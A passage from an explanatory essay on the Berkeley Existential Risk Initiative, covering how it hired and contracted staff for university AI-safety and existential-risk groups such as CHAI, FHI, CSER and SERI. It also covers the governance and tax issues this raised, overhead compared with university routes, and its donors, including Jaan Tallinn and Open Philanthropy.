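The most serious objection to this arrangement is that a university's rules exist for good reasons, and a professor shouldn't be able to avoid them by asking a friendly charity to do the hiring or contracting. If the university had handled it, other people could have applied for the job and other firms could have bid for the contract. The university would also have been responsible for the worker's safety and treatment.

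The objection seems weak for purchases. Public universities seek competing bids because they spend public money, or money that donors entrusted to a public body. A donor who gives to BERI has chosen a small charity that buys things quickly, and can stop giving if it pays too much. Most of BERI's purchases would also have been too small to require competitive bidding at Berkeley.

Hiring is harder to defend. BERI advertised the Massachusetts job publicly, but on a forum whose readers mostly belonged to one movement, and no rule required it to advertise. The main federal law against employment discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees, and California's covers those with at least five. BERI had 17 employees in 2022 and 30 in 2023, counting everyone it employed during the year. In 2017, with a volunteer director and a couple of part-time workers, it was probably too small for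 either law to apply to its hiring. A university has been subject to these laws for decades and has an office to enforce them.

BERI has its own bylaws, code of conduct for employees and contractors, conflict-of-interest policy, and policy against harassment and discrimination, all published on its *Transparency* page. Anyone can complain to the executive director, or anonymously to John Ford, a professional mediator whom BERI does not employ. An outside mediator is a good idea because BERI is so small that a complaint about a colleague would otherwise go to someone who works with that colleague every day.

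However, BERI invites complaints about its employees, contractors, board members and other representatives. A BERI engineer in a university laboratory takes her daily instructions from a professor, who is none of these. She could use the university's complaint process, and BERI, as her employer, would still have to respond if it knew that someone was harassing her. But she has to deal with two organizations, and BERI has no power to discipline the professor.

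BERI has also published independently audited accounts for 2017 and for each year from 2020 to 2023. Accountants only reviewed the 2019 accounts, which means they asked questions and looked for figures that seemed wrong but did not test the records in detail. BERI also had a committee to oversee its audit, and Charity Navigator, a site that rates charities, still listed the committee in its assessment of the 2024 filing. An audit gives some assurance that the accounts are accurate and that large sums have not gone missing, but it does not test whether BERI hired the best applicant or whether another firm would have charged less.

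BERI's governance was also lighter than a university's. In 2023 it had three voting board members, two of them independent, and reported on its tax form that it did not use an independent review to set its chief executive's pay. This is common in small charities, and Bernath's salary was not high for the San Francisco Bay Area. The engineers' and analysts' salaries probably deserved more attention, since BERI set them without the published pay scales that limit a university manager.

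BERI's registration record weakens the claim that its own legal duties are an adequate substitute. The nonprofit database Cause IQ showed BERI's California charity registration as "Delinquent" on March 5, 2025, a status that bars a charity from operating or soliciting for charitable purposes. Delinquency usually means that the state regulator has not received an annual form or fee, and BERI remained eligible for tax-deductible donations. It is a paperwork failure and no sign of dishonesty. But BERI's main promise to researchers was to handle administration, and a lapse in its own registration could interrupt support for every group at once.

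The university also keeps some control. BERI can employ anyone it likes, but only the university can give that person a visiting title, a Berkeley email address or a key to the building, so someone at Berkeley must have agreed to Barrett's appointment. Such approval is easier to get than a staff job and doesn't let other candidates compete, but it means BERI cannot place people in a university without the university's knowledge.

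The objection is strongest for full-time staff who spend a year or more doing a laboratory's central work. BERI could answer much of it at little cost by advertising those jobs widely, where a university would, and reserving the quick, informal route for short contracts and trials.

### What it meant for the worker

People who worked through BERI could start quickly, and experienced engineers or analysts could earn a good salary, but they gave up some job security. A contractor might leave another job for a two-month trial and then get no more work. In 2017 BERI told Open Philanthropy that it was difficult to run this kind of organization without being able to guarantee contractors at least a year's funding.

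Grants still determined how long the jobs lasted. The researchers funded by the November 2019 grant had one year of support, and the engineer in Massachusetts had at least one. An engineer with a young family might reasonably prefer a lower salary and the security of a long-established university, but a year of paid work on AI safety could be very attractive to someone between a degree and an industry job.

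BERI also provided few benefits. It reported no pension contributions in 2022 or 2023, whereas the University of California runs a pension plan for its career staff. BERI spent $36,009 on other employee benefits in 2022, or about $2,100 for each of its 17 employees, some of whom may have worked part-time or for only part of the year. Contractors generally get no benefits. They also pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax, about 15 percent of their earnings, so they need a noticeably higher rate than employees to end up with the same income.

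Outside status can also make it harder to build a university career. A BERI employee who does well in a laboratory isn't automatically in line for promotion there, and if the professor later gets money for a university post, the employee may have to compete for it in an open search. This could matter a great deal to a researcher who hopes to become a professor, though little to an engineer headed for industry.

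BERI was still hiring for university groups in April 2026, when it was advertising for a part-time executive research assistant at the Princeton Safe Robotics Laboratory.

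## How the arrangement differed at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford

BERI's work for CHAI was fairly simple legally, because both organizations were in California. Two of BERI's other early collaborators, FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge, were more than 5,000 miles away and employed people under British law. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), run by Stanford faculty and students, was close by, but most of the money BERI received for it was to pay summer fellows.

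### Early work for Oxford

In its 2017 proposal, BERI expected to support FHI within a year, but Open Philanthropy's first grant included no money for this. The grant covered only BERI's operations, budgeted at $162,490 over eighteen months, and the contractors for CHAI. It left out another $245,810 that BERI had budgeted for extra work, some of it for other researchers. To help FHI, BERI would have had to use other donors' money or its staff's spare time.

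BERI planned to offer its event coordinator only in the San Francisco Bay Area, so FHI, in Oxford, could not have used the service that CHAI's administrator had praised. A contractor in California can typeset a paper just as well for an Oxford researcher as for a Berkeley one, though the time difference may delay replies until the next day. BERI also hoped eventually to book travel, sponsor visiting researchers and pay for workshops, which would have suited FHI because it had many visitors.

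FHI and BERI had people in common. Kyle Scott had moved from FHI to BERI in 2017. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), has a photograph of the team behind FHI's Governance of AI Program, which launched that year. The photograph includes Roxanne Heston, the coordinator BERI had hired for CHAI's workshop. The program later became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. BERI supported GovAI while it was still part of FHI.

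Anders Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence. In his account of its growth and final years, he credits FHI's own administrators with keeping it running and does not mention BERI. This suggests BERI's part was small, although a history of research ideas would be unlikely to include details such as who paid for copy editing.

### The faculty's freeze

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which administered its grants and staff contracts. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. That is a lot of people for a humanities faculty's office to look after, especially when many are on short contracts funded by outside donors.

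FHI had enough money by then. In 2018 Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures promised it up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School (2018), which had funded FHI in its first decade, the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. FHI never spent a large part of the grant. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and later to its refusal to allow any.

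FHI once had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into its account at the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of its administrators jokingly made that amount of work a unit, "the Oxford". At three minutes an email, it is about fifteen hours. BERI could have avoided this problem by holding the grant itself and paying FHI's bills.

BERI could do much less about appointments. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to make a senior appointment if the candidate's discipline belonged to another faculty, and that it struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which sometimes excluded people from under-represented groups. If he is right, this is a serious criticism, because university hiring rules are supposed to give outsiders a fair chance. BERI could pay such people as contractors but could not make them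 Oxford research fellows.

The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Because the university made it very hard to dismiss anyone, FHI usually gave people contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of them. An institute that extends so few short contracts shrinks quickly when it cannot hire. Sandberg reports that FHI lost its lead researchers and most of its promising junior ones.

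The freeze may not have stopped all new money immediately. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 to FHI for its early-career research programs, paid through the university over two years. The parties may have agreed to the grant before the freeze, or the faculty may have made an exception.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024. Its closing statement attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

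Both accounts come from FHI, and neither gives the faculty's reasons for the freeze or the closure. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He also admits faults that the faculty might have complained about, saying that FHI put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

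In his contribution to the report, Bostrom contrasts "the caliber of our people" with that of typical university administrators. If people at FHI talked like this while they still needed the faculty's administrators, it would not have helped relations between them.

### GovAI leaves the university

GovAI had grown into FHI's largest team by the time it left Oxford in 2021. In 2020, people who wanted to work with GovAI still wrote to an email address at the philosophy faculty. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Another reason for the change was that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, was moving to the AI company DeepMind.

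While GovAI was part of a university, it could use BERI's help with hiring and purchases. After leaving, it needed a legal entity to operate under, so it arranged fiscal sponsorship with the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI reported that leaving had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and planning new programs. It raised $3.8 million in 2021, while the faculty's freeze on FHI was still in force. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, who had also funded BERI.

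GovAI's departure is good evidence that outside help was not enough for a large team. BERI could make working inside the university easier, but GovAI wanted to choose its own staff and raise its own money. By leaving, it gave up its formal place at a famous university, which can matter to young researchers and to officials deciding whose advice to take. In its report, GovAI thanked FHI and Oxford for "an excellent initial home".

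### The Future of Humanity Foundation

FHI's supporters also set up a British charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, to do some of what BERI did. It became a company in March 2020 and a registered charity that November. It received an early grant of $200,000 from the EA Meta Fund, a pool of donations for organizations that support other effective altruist work. According to EA Funds' *July 2020* (2020), the fund managers hoped the foundation would let FHI act more quickly while keeping the benefits of belonging to a leading university. It would provide money and administrative help, support research collaborations and help FHI hire.

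The managers pointed to the Forethought Foundation, which played a similar role for the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research center. They called that arrangement "tried and tested" and cited its apparent success, but gave no figures for the time it had saved. They also valued the grant as an experiment that other groups could learn from.

| | BERI | Future of Humanity Foundation |
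|---|---|---|
| Registered as a charity in | United States | England and Wales |
| Intended beneficiaries | Many university groups | FHI, and other projects on humanity's long-term prospects |
| Link to FHI's leadership | None on its board in 2023 | Bostrom chaired the trustees |
| Could employ people in Britain | With some difficulty | Yes |
| Could make Oxford appointments | No | No |

The foundation was better placed than BERI to help FHI because, as a British charity, it could run an ordinary British payroll, and its staff would have been in the same country as the researchers. But Bostrom, as its chair, was helping to decide how much support his own institute should get. BERI could more easily refuse a poor request from FHI because it was a separate organization with other groups to support.

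The Charity Commission's public record for the Future of Humanity Foundation lists Tallinn, Nick Beckstead, Tanya Singh and Malo Bourgon as four other trustees. Singh also appears in the photograph of FHI's governance team. Beckstead had not taken part in advising on the EA Meta Fund's grant.

The foundation operated on a small scale compared with an institute of 40 staff. In the year to March 2022 it received about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, perhaps enough to employ one or two people. Its accounts for the following two years were overdue by August 2025. The figures don't show what it bought for FHI, or whether the freeze limited what it could usefully buy.

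Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, used another route when it recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating expenses, paid through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay for administration outside the university as well as research inside it.

### Whether outside help affected the conflict

No source shows whether BERI and the other outside bodies eased FHI's conflict with the faculty, postponed it or made it worse. These bodies must have saved FHI's staff some work. The faculty may have benefited too, because its office did not have to process the invoices that BERI paid.

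Outside help could also have postponed a confrontation. An institute that can get urgent tasks done elsewhere has less reason to repair its relationship with the university's administrators. Sandberg admitted that FHI neglected university politics, which fits this explanation, but FHI might have done so even without outside help. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to shield researchers from the university's bureaucracy as much as possible without ignoring institutional politics.

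The faculty may also have resented the workarounds. A head of administration who learns that an institute's helpers work for a charity in California might reasonably wonder who is responsible for them. But there is no direct evidence that anyone at Oxford objected to BERI or had even heard of it. The foundation became a company in the year the freeze began, but the public accounts don't give the month of the freeze, so they don't show which came first.

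BERI probably made little difference to the outcome, because the main dispute was about appointments and money inside the university, where BERI had no authority. Sandberg notes that FHI also lost the ability to update its website in 2022. Lending FHI a web developer, as BERI had for CHAI, would presumably not have helped if the university controlled access.

### Cambridge

CSER and FHI had close ties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, helped start CSER in 2012 and became its first executive director.

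BERI had a small collaboration with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) before BERI issued its first open call in 2020. CSER probably needed BERI less than FHI did. Its first executive director was an experienced administrator who knew how an old university could obstruct a research center's work. CSER also seems to have been able to hire. In a report written in February 2020, it announced that it had taken on four new team members and was recruiting four more, although the pandemic then disrupted its plans. Tallinn had co-founded CSER, so the center did not need BERI to introduce it to him.

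CSER worked with BERI and was expanding the year Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI, which is some evidence that BERI's help doesn't turn a university against a research group. This is only one comparison, though, and a faculty has little reason to object to outside help it barely notices.

BERI also worked with at least one British university where it had no such connections. Teesside University seems to have treated BERI's support much like an ordinary research award, with start and end dates and an entry in its public database. This arrangement is somewhat slower for the researcher, but her university knows who is supporting her.

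### Tax, payroll and visas in Britain

Contractors were the easiest workers for BERI to pay abroad. A freelance editor in Oxford could invoice BERI, receive dollars or pounds and report the income to the British tax authority herself, so BERI would not have to run a British payroll. But if she worked set hours under a professor's direction, a British tribunal could decide that she was legally an employee or a "worker" with rights such as paid holiday, even if she had signed a contract as a freelancer.

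Employing someone in Britain takes more work. British law gives employees at least 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year, and employers must enroll most of them in a pension scheme and contribute to it unless the employee opts out. Since BERI made no pension contributions in 2022 or 2023, it probably had few or no ordinary British employees on its own payroll. It may have used contractors or paid another company to employ people locally.

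BERI could not easily solve visa problems either. A foreign researcher who wants to work in Britain often needs an employer with a government license to sponsor her. Oxford and Cambridge can sponsor researchers, but a charity with no British operation cannot. If a faculty refused to appoint a researcher from Brazil, for example, BERI could pay her to work from there, but she would miss the lunches and seminars that were much of the reason for joining FHI.

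Donors also face tax problems when they give across borders. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Support FHI* told American donors to give through Americans for Oxford, a charity that raises money for the university, so they could already support FHI and claim a tax deduction without BERI. BERI's advantage was that it could spend money on FHI's behalf without first paying it into an Oxford account. BERI has also registered with the Dutch tax authority as a public benefit organization, which makes gifts from Dutch donors tax-deductible. This helps BERI raise money in the Netherlands but does not simplify employing people there.

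### Stanford's summer fellows

In January 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI find more groups to work with. SERI, one of BERI's newer collaborations, became a substantial one in 2021.

Open Philanthropy supported SERI itself in January 2021, and in March it recommended $210,000 for BERI to pay stipends to the fellows in SERI's summer research program. Tallinn gave $333,000 for BERI's collaboration with SERI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, according to *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, a page in Longterm Wiki's online database of grants. The database lists another $400,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for the 2022 summer fellowships.

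The Long-Term Future Fund added $60,000 for cases in which "university systems are unable to help". This role was very close to BERI's original purpose at Berkeley. SERI could use Stanford's administration for ordinary expenses and ask BERI for help when that failed, without knowing in advance what it would need. The four grants came to about $1 million.

Paying summer fellows differs from employing an engineer for a year because BERI had to pay a group of people at about the same time, for a few months, and then a different group the next summer. This can be awkward for an office set up for permanent staff, particularly if some of the fellows are students at other universities and aren't in its systems. A small charity can do it with a short agreement and a bank transfer for each person, if it gets the tax right.

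American tax law counts a stipend for living expenses as income. The payer usually doesn't withhold tax from an American student's fellowship, so a student who spends the whole stipend over the summer may get an unwelcome tax bill the following spring. If a foreign fellow who is not a US resident for tax purposes does the research in the United States, the payer generally has to withhold 30 percent, or 14 percent if she is on a student visa, unless a tax treaty sets a lower rate. The difference between those two rates is $1,120 on a $7,000 stipend. If she does the research from her home country, the United States generally does not tax the stipend.

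BERI needed to know each fellow's tax residence, visa and place of work before paying. Under immigration law, a foreign student in the United States may also need permission to work off campus if her fellowship counts as a job. Stanford has an office that advises its foreign students on these rules, but fellows from elsewhere would have to ask their own universities. SERI's summer programs continued to expand, and the MATS training program for AI safety researchers later grew out of SERI.

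## How donors paid for the support

BERI needed donors to fund the stipends for SERI's fellows and the staff who handled the payments. It therefore needed both gifts earmarked for a single collaboration and core support, which covered its own staff and running costs.

BERI didn't bill its collaborators, so it couldn't pay for its office by adding something to each bill, as a company that lent engineers to laboratories would. Nor could it use money given for CHAI to pay a bookkeeper unless the donor allowed it. Even with millions of dollars in earmarked gifts, BERI needed core support to pay the staff who hired the engineers, and without the earmarked gifts those staff would have had little to spend on the researchers.

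### The 2017 budget

In its 2017 proposal, BERI put its core costs at $162,490 for eighteen months. This would pay for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer for the website, internal policies and grant proposals. The contractors for CHAI would cost another $241,400. Open Philanthropy granted the full $403,890.

Core costs were 40 percent of the total, or 67 cents for every dollar spent on contractors. If Open Philanthropy had also funded the optional extension of $245,810 for more contractors, the same core staff would have managed $487,210 of contract work, and the core share would have fallen to 25 percent. That figure is a little too low, because the budget added no core costs for the extension, and managing twice as much contract work would surely have taken more of the operations manager's time.

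A new charity has to set up payroll, bookkeeping and legal compliance before it can hire its first contractor. Many of these costs barely depend on how many groups it serves, which helps explain a share as high as 40 percent. In 2024, for example, BERI spent about $85,000 on accountants, lawyers and insurance, according to the tax filing on Siviq. It would probably have needed most of that even with half as many collaborators.

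BERI also had little money of its own in 2017. It counted about $50,000 as available, but this included nearly $15,000 that donors had only pledged and a $5,000 loan due that year. Its planned core costs were about $9,000 a month, so without a large grant it could have paid them for roughly five months. BERI wanted funding for at least a year and a half because it was hard to justify putting core staff time into projects that might run out of money before they finished.

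### Core costs as BERI grew

In 2024, management and general costs were $413,157, or 5.5 percent of BERI's spending. Its total spending that year was about 28 times the yearly rate in the 2017 budget, while management costs were less than four times the planned core costs.

The two percentages measure somewhat different things. The 2017 budget counted all of the operations manager's pay as core, including pay for the hours they would spend on CHAI's contractors. On a tax form, a charity can count pay for such hours as a program cost. BERI's 2024 spending also included $2.5 million in grants to other organizations and individuals, which take less work per dollar than employing people. Without those grants, the management share is about 8 percent. Even so, spreading the fixed costs over more work clearly reduced the cost of delivering each dollar of support.

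In its goals for 2024, BERI reported that its full-time core staff had grown from one person to two during 2023, when it was working with 37 university groups. Excluding $389,745 in grant money that BERI returned, management costs that year were about $353,000, or less than $10,000 per group, and BERI's managers also oversaw a large training program.

Donors gave much more for particular projects than for the organization itself. At the end of 2023, BERI held $5.4 million restricted by donors to particular purposes and $697,000 it could use freely, according to Siviq. A year later, it held $3.4 million in restricted net assets and $891,000 in unrestricted ones. Some of those net assets were computers and other equipment, not money BERI could spend. Even if all the equipment was unrestricted, BERI would have had about $505,000 left, enough for more than a year of management costs.

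Open Philanthropy's published grants show a similar pattern. It recommended $150,000 in general support in January 2020 and another $100,000 later. BERI could spend this money on whatever it thought most useful, including its own staff. These two grants and the core part of the 2017 grant came to $412,490. The single grant for CHAI's computing cluster was more than two and a half times that total.

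Some earmarked grants were small, such as the $30,000 over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for BERI to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. BERI has to track $10,000 a year separately, much as it would $1 million, so small earmarks take a disproportionate amount of core staff time. The $70,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a larger 2024 cohort was less restrictive because it supported the whole university program and let BERI choose the groups.

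BERI also earned interest on donations it had not yet spent. Its investment income was $132,996 in 2024, equal to almost a third of its management costs. A charity can usually spend interest freely unless the donor has said otherwise, so large earmarked balances may have indirectly helped pay for the core staff. But BERI could not rely on this income, because it shrinks as the donations are spent.

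### What happens to $100,000

A donor who wants to help a Berkeley research group can pay either the university or BERI. The university may treat the payment as a research grant or as a gift. It is typically a grant when the funder wants a defined project and formal reports. A gift can still be earmarked but carries fewer obligations. At the University of California's average overhead rate of about 55 percent, a $100,000 grant covers about $64,500 in direct costs ($100,000 ÷ 1.55). Berkeley deducts a fee from gifts.

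The table compares these routes with BERI's, assuming that a donor to BERI also pays a proportionate share of its core or management costs. The 5 percent gift fee is an example, and each percentage point changes the result by $1,000.

| How the donor gives $100,000 | General costs | Left for the group |
|---|---|---|
| University grant, overhead at 55 percent | $35,500 | $64,500 |
| University gift, fee at 5 percent | $5,000 | $95,000 |
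| BERI, as in the 2017 budget | $40,200 | $59,800 |
| BERI, 2017 budget with the extension | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| BERI, management share in 2024 | $5,500 | $94,500 |

In 2017, giving through BERI cost about as much as a university grant with full overhead. By 2024, it cost about as much as a gift to the university with a 5 percent fee. A donor could also earmark the whole $100,000 for the group, but another donor then had to pay BERI's core costs, including its staff.

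Avoiding overhead is a weak reason to choose BERI when the university will accept the money as a gift. It is a stronger reason when the money would otherwise be a grant charged the full overhead rate, though many private funders refuse to pay that rate, and universities generally exclude expensive equipment from the calculation. BERI's flexibility is still a better reason, since a group that gets $95,000 at the university may not be able to spend it on what it needs.

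The arrangement also raises a question of fairness, because a BERI engineer in a Berkeley laboratory uses the university's building and network, but the university receives no overhead on her salary. One engineer at a spare desk costs the university little, and her work benefits it. If most of a laboratory's staff worked this way, the university could reasonably ask BERI or the donor to contribute.

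A gift to a university normally stays under that university's control if the professor moves, unless the university agrees to transfer it. BERI controls the gifts it receives, so it can keep supporting a researcher who changes universities, as long as this fits the donor's terms and she still qualifies.

### Groups that received money both ways

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes applications and assessments, and donors such as Tallinn then make the grants. The fund publishes a table of its recommendations that lists the donor, the group and the receiving charity (the legal body that takes the money). The table shows that several groups received money through both their university and BERI.

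| Group | Through the university or its fundraising charity | Through BERI |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $779,000 (2020) and $898,000 for Critch's work (2021) | $498,000 (2021), $168,000 (2022), $631,000 (2023) |
| SERI | $125,000 (2020) | $347,000 (2021) |
| CSER | $90,000 (2019) and $145,000 (2021) | $20,000 (2020), $37,000 (2021) |
| FHI | $248,000 for its Research Scholars Programme (2020) | $495,000 (2021) |
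| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $380,000 (2023) | $329,000 (2026) |

Stanford's and Chicago's groups seem to have switched from receiving money through their universities to receiving it through BERI. The fund gives no reason for either change, and the other groups don't fit this pattern. CSER received money both ways in the first round of 2021, with about four-fifths of it going through Cambridge in America, the university's American fundraising charity. In the same round, the UC Berkeley Foundation received the $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI, months after Tallinn had given BERI money for engineers there.

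For FHI, the change came soon after Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. The timing suggests a link, but the fund's table does not record one. BERI received another $270,000 for GovAI in the first round of 2021, while GovAI was still part of FHI. In the next round, GovAI's $591,000 went to its new fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. A donor could thus keep supporting the team after it left the university by naming a different charity to receive the money.

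The fund's donors also continued to give to universities. In 2021 Cambridge in America received $1 million for David Krueger's research group, and in 2024 the University of California received $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor. Also in 2024, the fund recommended $4 million for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and said that part of the money could go to overhead.

Between 2020 and 2024, the fund recommended about $4.6 million in grants to BERI. It labeled only $433,000 as general support, and $247,000 of that was probably for engineers, since CHAI announced it as money for its collaboration with BERI. If so, the remaining general support was about 4 percent of the total. The rest of the $4.6 million was for named university collaborations and a few programs that BERI hosted.

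### Who the donors were

BERI had received about $17 million by July 2022, according to totals that the user sawyer, presumably Sawyer Bernath, added to its EA Forum entry.

| Funder | Given by July 2022 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Over $7 million | 41 percent |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $3.3 million | 19 percent |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $1.6 million | 9 percent |
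| Future Fund | $100,000 | Under 1 percent |
| Others | About $5 million | 29 percent |

The "over $1.6 million" attributed to the fund was probably Tallinn's money as well, since the fund's table lists $1,616,000 from him for BERI by that date. The table also lists $298,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, which BERI may have counted among the others. If so, Tallinn had given about half of all the money BERI had received. But much of his money was for BERI to pass on to other charities, so that share overstates how much he paid for university collaborations.

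For later years, the best public evidence comes from the tax filings of the charities that gave BERI money. Grantable, a website that compiles such filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024. The figures below are in millions of dollars. BERI's total income is higher because it includes interest, other receipts, and gifts from individuals, who don't file these forms. The totals can also differ because charities and BERI may record the same payment in different years.

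| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5.17 | 4.81 | 1.51 |
| Founders Pledge | 0.02 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| National Philanthropic Trust | – | – | 0.21 | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| Vanguard Charitable | – | 0.03 | – | – | 0.76 |
| Other listed grantmakers | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| BERI's total income | 1.95 | 2.80 | 6.86 | 7.27 | 5.76 |
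| BERI's total spending | 2.80 | 2.45 | 3.43 | 6.95 | 7.57 |

The four named charities all run donor-advised funds, and they account for 96 percent of the grants that Grantable lists. Their filings identify the charity that sent the money but usually not the person who recommended the grant. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but other donors can have accounts there too.

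Tallinn almost certainly sent some of his grants to BERI through Founders Pledge, because the amounts match. In 2021 Founders Pledge gave BERI $1,596,000 for six purposes, including CSER, SERI, FHI and a program for machine learning engineers. Tallinn's six recommended grants to BERI from the second round of 2020 to the second round of 2021 add up to exactly that amount. Founders Pledge's smaller totals for 2020 and 2022 also match his grants for the collaborations it names.

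BERI also keeps a list of its donors, last updated in July 2025. It can be more informative than the tax filings because it may include the name of the person who advised a donor-advised fund. But BERI publishes a name only with the donor's permission and combines the other gifts into a total for each year. This protects donors who want privacy, though some unnamed donors may not have replied when BERI asked. As a result, outsiders can't work out exactly how much BERI depends on any one person.

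BERI's income in 2022 and 2023 was not typical because it included donations for MATS, a training program. MATS's *Financial Transparency* describes BERI as the program's fiscal sponsor until 2024. In 2023, BERI spent $3.7 million on MATS, more than half of its total spending, and about $2.5 million on university collaborations. Its income was even less typical in 2017, when it received $8.28 million and spent only $0.67 million, according to Siviq, largely because of Tallinn's donations for regranting. The totals on BERI's tax forms for 2023 and 2024 match those in its audited accounts.

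### Depending on a few donors

BERI spent little on fundraising because it had a few rich donors. It reported fundraising costs of $4,176 in 2024, less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar of contributions. A charity raising the same amount from thousands of people would have to pay for staff, mailings and events. BERI's staff could instead spend nearly all their time supporting researchers.

The drawback is that income can fall quickly. Grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation dropped by $3.3 million between 2023 and 2024, and contributions to BERI fell by 28 percent. Part of the reason may be that MATS was becoming independent. BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, about seven months of spending at that year's rate. A charity can plan for a shortfall like this if it received grants in earlier years to spend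 over several. But savings earmarked for one group offer limited protection, because BERI cannot spend them on another.

The Future Fund's money came from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. BERI's reported $100,000 from the fund was small compared with its other income, so losing this donor was a much smaller problem than losing Tallinn or Open Philanthropy would have been.

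BERI's sources became more varied. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation provided 91 percent of the grants that Grantable lists for 2022 but 34 percent of those for 2024, when eight organizations gave. One was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, which gave $365,000 for the collaboration with CHAI. The eight may not all be independent donors, because Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and gives through more than one charity, and Good Ventures, another of the eight, is Open Philanthropy's partner.

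BERI reported that 87.9 percent of its support over the five years to 2024 counted as public support under the official test for public charities, far above the one-third usually required. The test counts an ordinary donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, which for BERI was about $492,000 over the five years. But it generally counts gifts from other public charities in full, including those from donor-advised funds. A single donor could therefore give BERI several million dollars through a donor-advised fund without lowering the percentage.

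Earmarking also gives donors a lot of influence over which groups get substantial help. BERI decides which groups to accept, but a new group may have no donor of its own. A group that donors already knew could get an engineer for a year, while an unknown professor depended on whatever general funds BERI could spare. In 2024, BERI spent $197,000 on its trial collaborators, about 5 percent of what it spent on university collaborations. Trials are meant to be small, so this does not show that BERI neglected them.

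General support lets BERI correct some of this imbalance. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $549,000 in general support, more than BERI's management costs in 2024. Tallinn was to provide $221,000, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Good Ventures, was to provide the other $328,000.

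## Jaan Tallinn's grants through BERI, 2017 to 2019

Open Philanthropy funded BERI in July 2017 to provide services to researchers. On September 25, BERI also announced a grants program and its first two grants, $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute. In December, Jaan Tallinn gave the program about $5 million, according to Timelines Wiki. That was more than twelve times what Open Philanthropy had given for BERI's staff and its work with CHAI.

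Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, helped found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute before BERI existed. By July 2022 he had given BERI at least $7 million, most of it in the December gift.

### Why a rich donor would use a small charity

A donor who gives away millions of dollars a year needs staff to find good recipients, question them, draft the agreements and check afterward what they did. Tallinn could have given the money directly to MIRI or any other charity, but BERI already had a few people who knew the field.

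He could also have set up an American private foundation. A foundation must pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year and pay tax on its investment income. It must also get IRS approval of its procedures before giving individuals money for study, travel or similar purposes. A public charity has none of these requirements, which made BERI particularly convenient for supporting people who did not work for a charity or university.

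Giving to an intermediary also lets a donor part with money before choosing its recipients. American taxpayers often do this in December to claim a deduction for that year. It is unclear whether an American deduction mattered to Tallinn, but BERI received his money in a single month and spent much of it over the next two years.

Once Tallinn had donated the money, it legally belonged to BERI. He could suggest recipients, but BERI's board had to make the decision and take responsibility for it. In practice, a charity that ignored such a large donor's suggestions could not expect another donation.

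### How a donation became a grant

Critch was the main link between Tallinn and the recipients. When BERI announced in 2019 that it would stop this work, it called him "instrumental in making grants funded by Jaan's donations". This could mean that he found recipients, assessed them, persuaded Tallinn to fund them, or did all three.

BERI also relied on researchers' opinions. Its 2017 tax return, which Siviq reproduces in part, describes projects to reduce dangers from technologies that BERI's research collaborators considered serious threats to civilization. These collaborators had to have existential risk as their main career ambition and main intellectual focus. They would know the subject well, but because the field is small, they would also be likely to know the applicants.

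The clearest account of the approval process comes from BERI's 2018 competition for individuals. A selection committee sent its recommendations to the First Grant Fund Committee and BERI's board. After they approved a grant, BERI drafted an agreement, paid the winner and explained what it would want to know about the project. Grants to organizations probably also went through the First Grant Fund Committee and the board, but without a competition.

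BERI reported its grants in regular activity updates on its blog. Timelines Wiki used these updates to compile the following record, which ends in April 2018.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | – |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | – |
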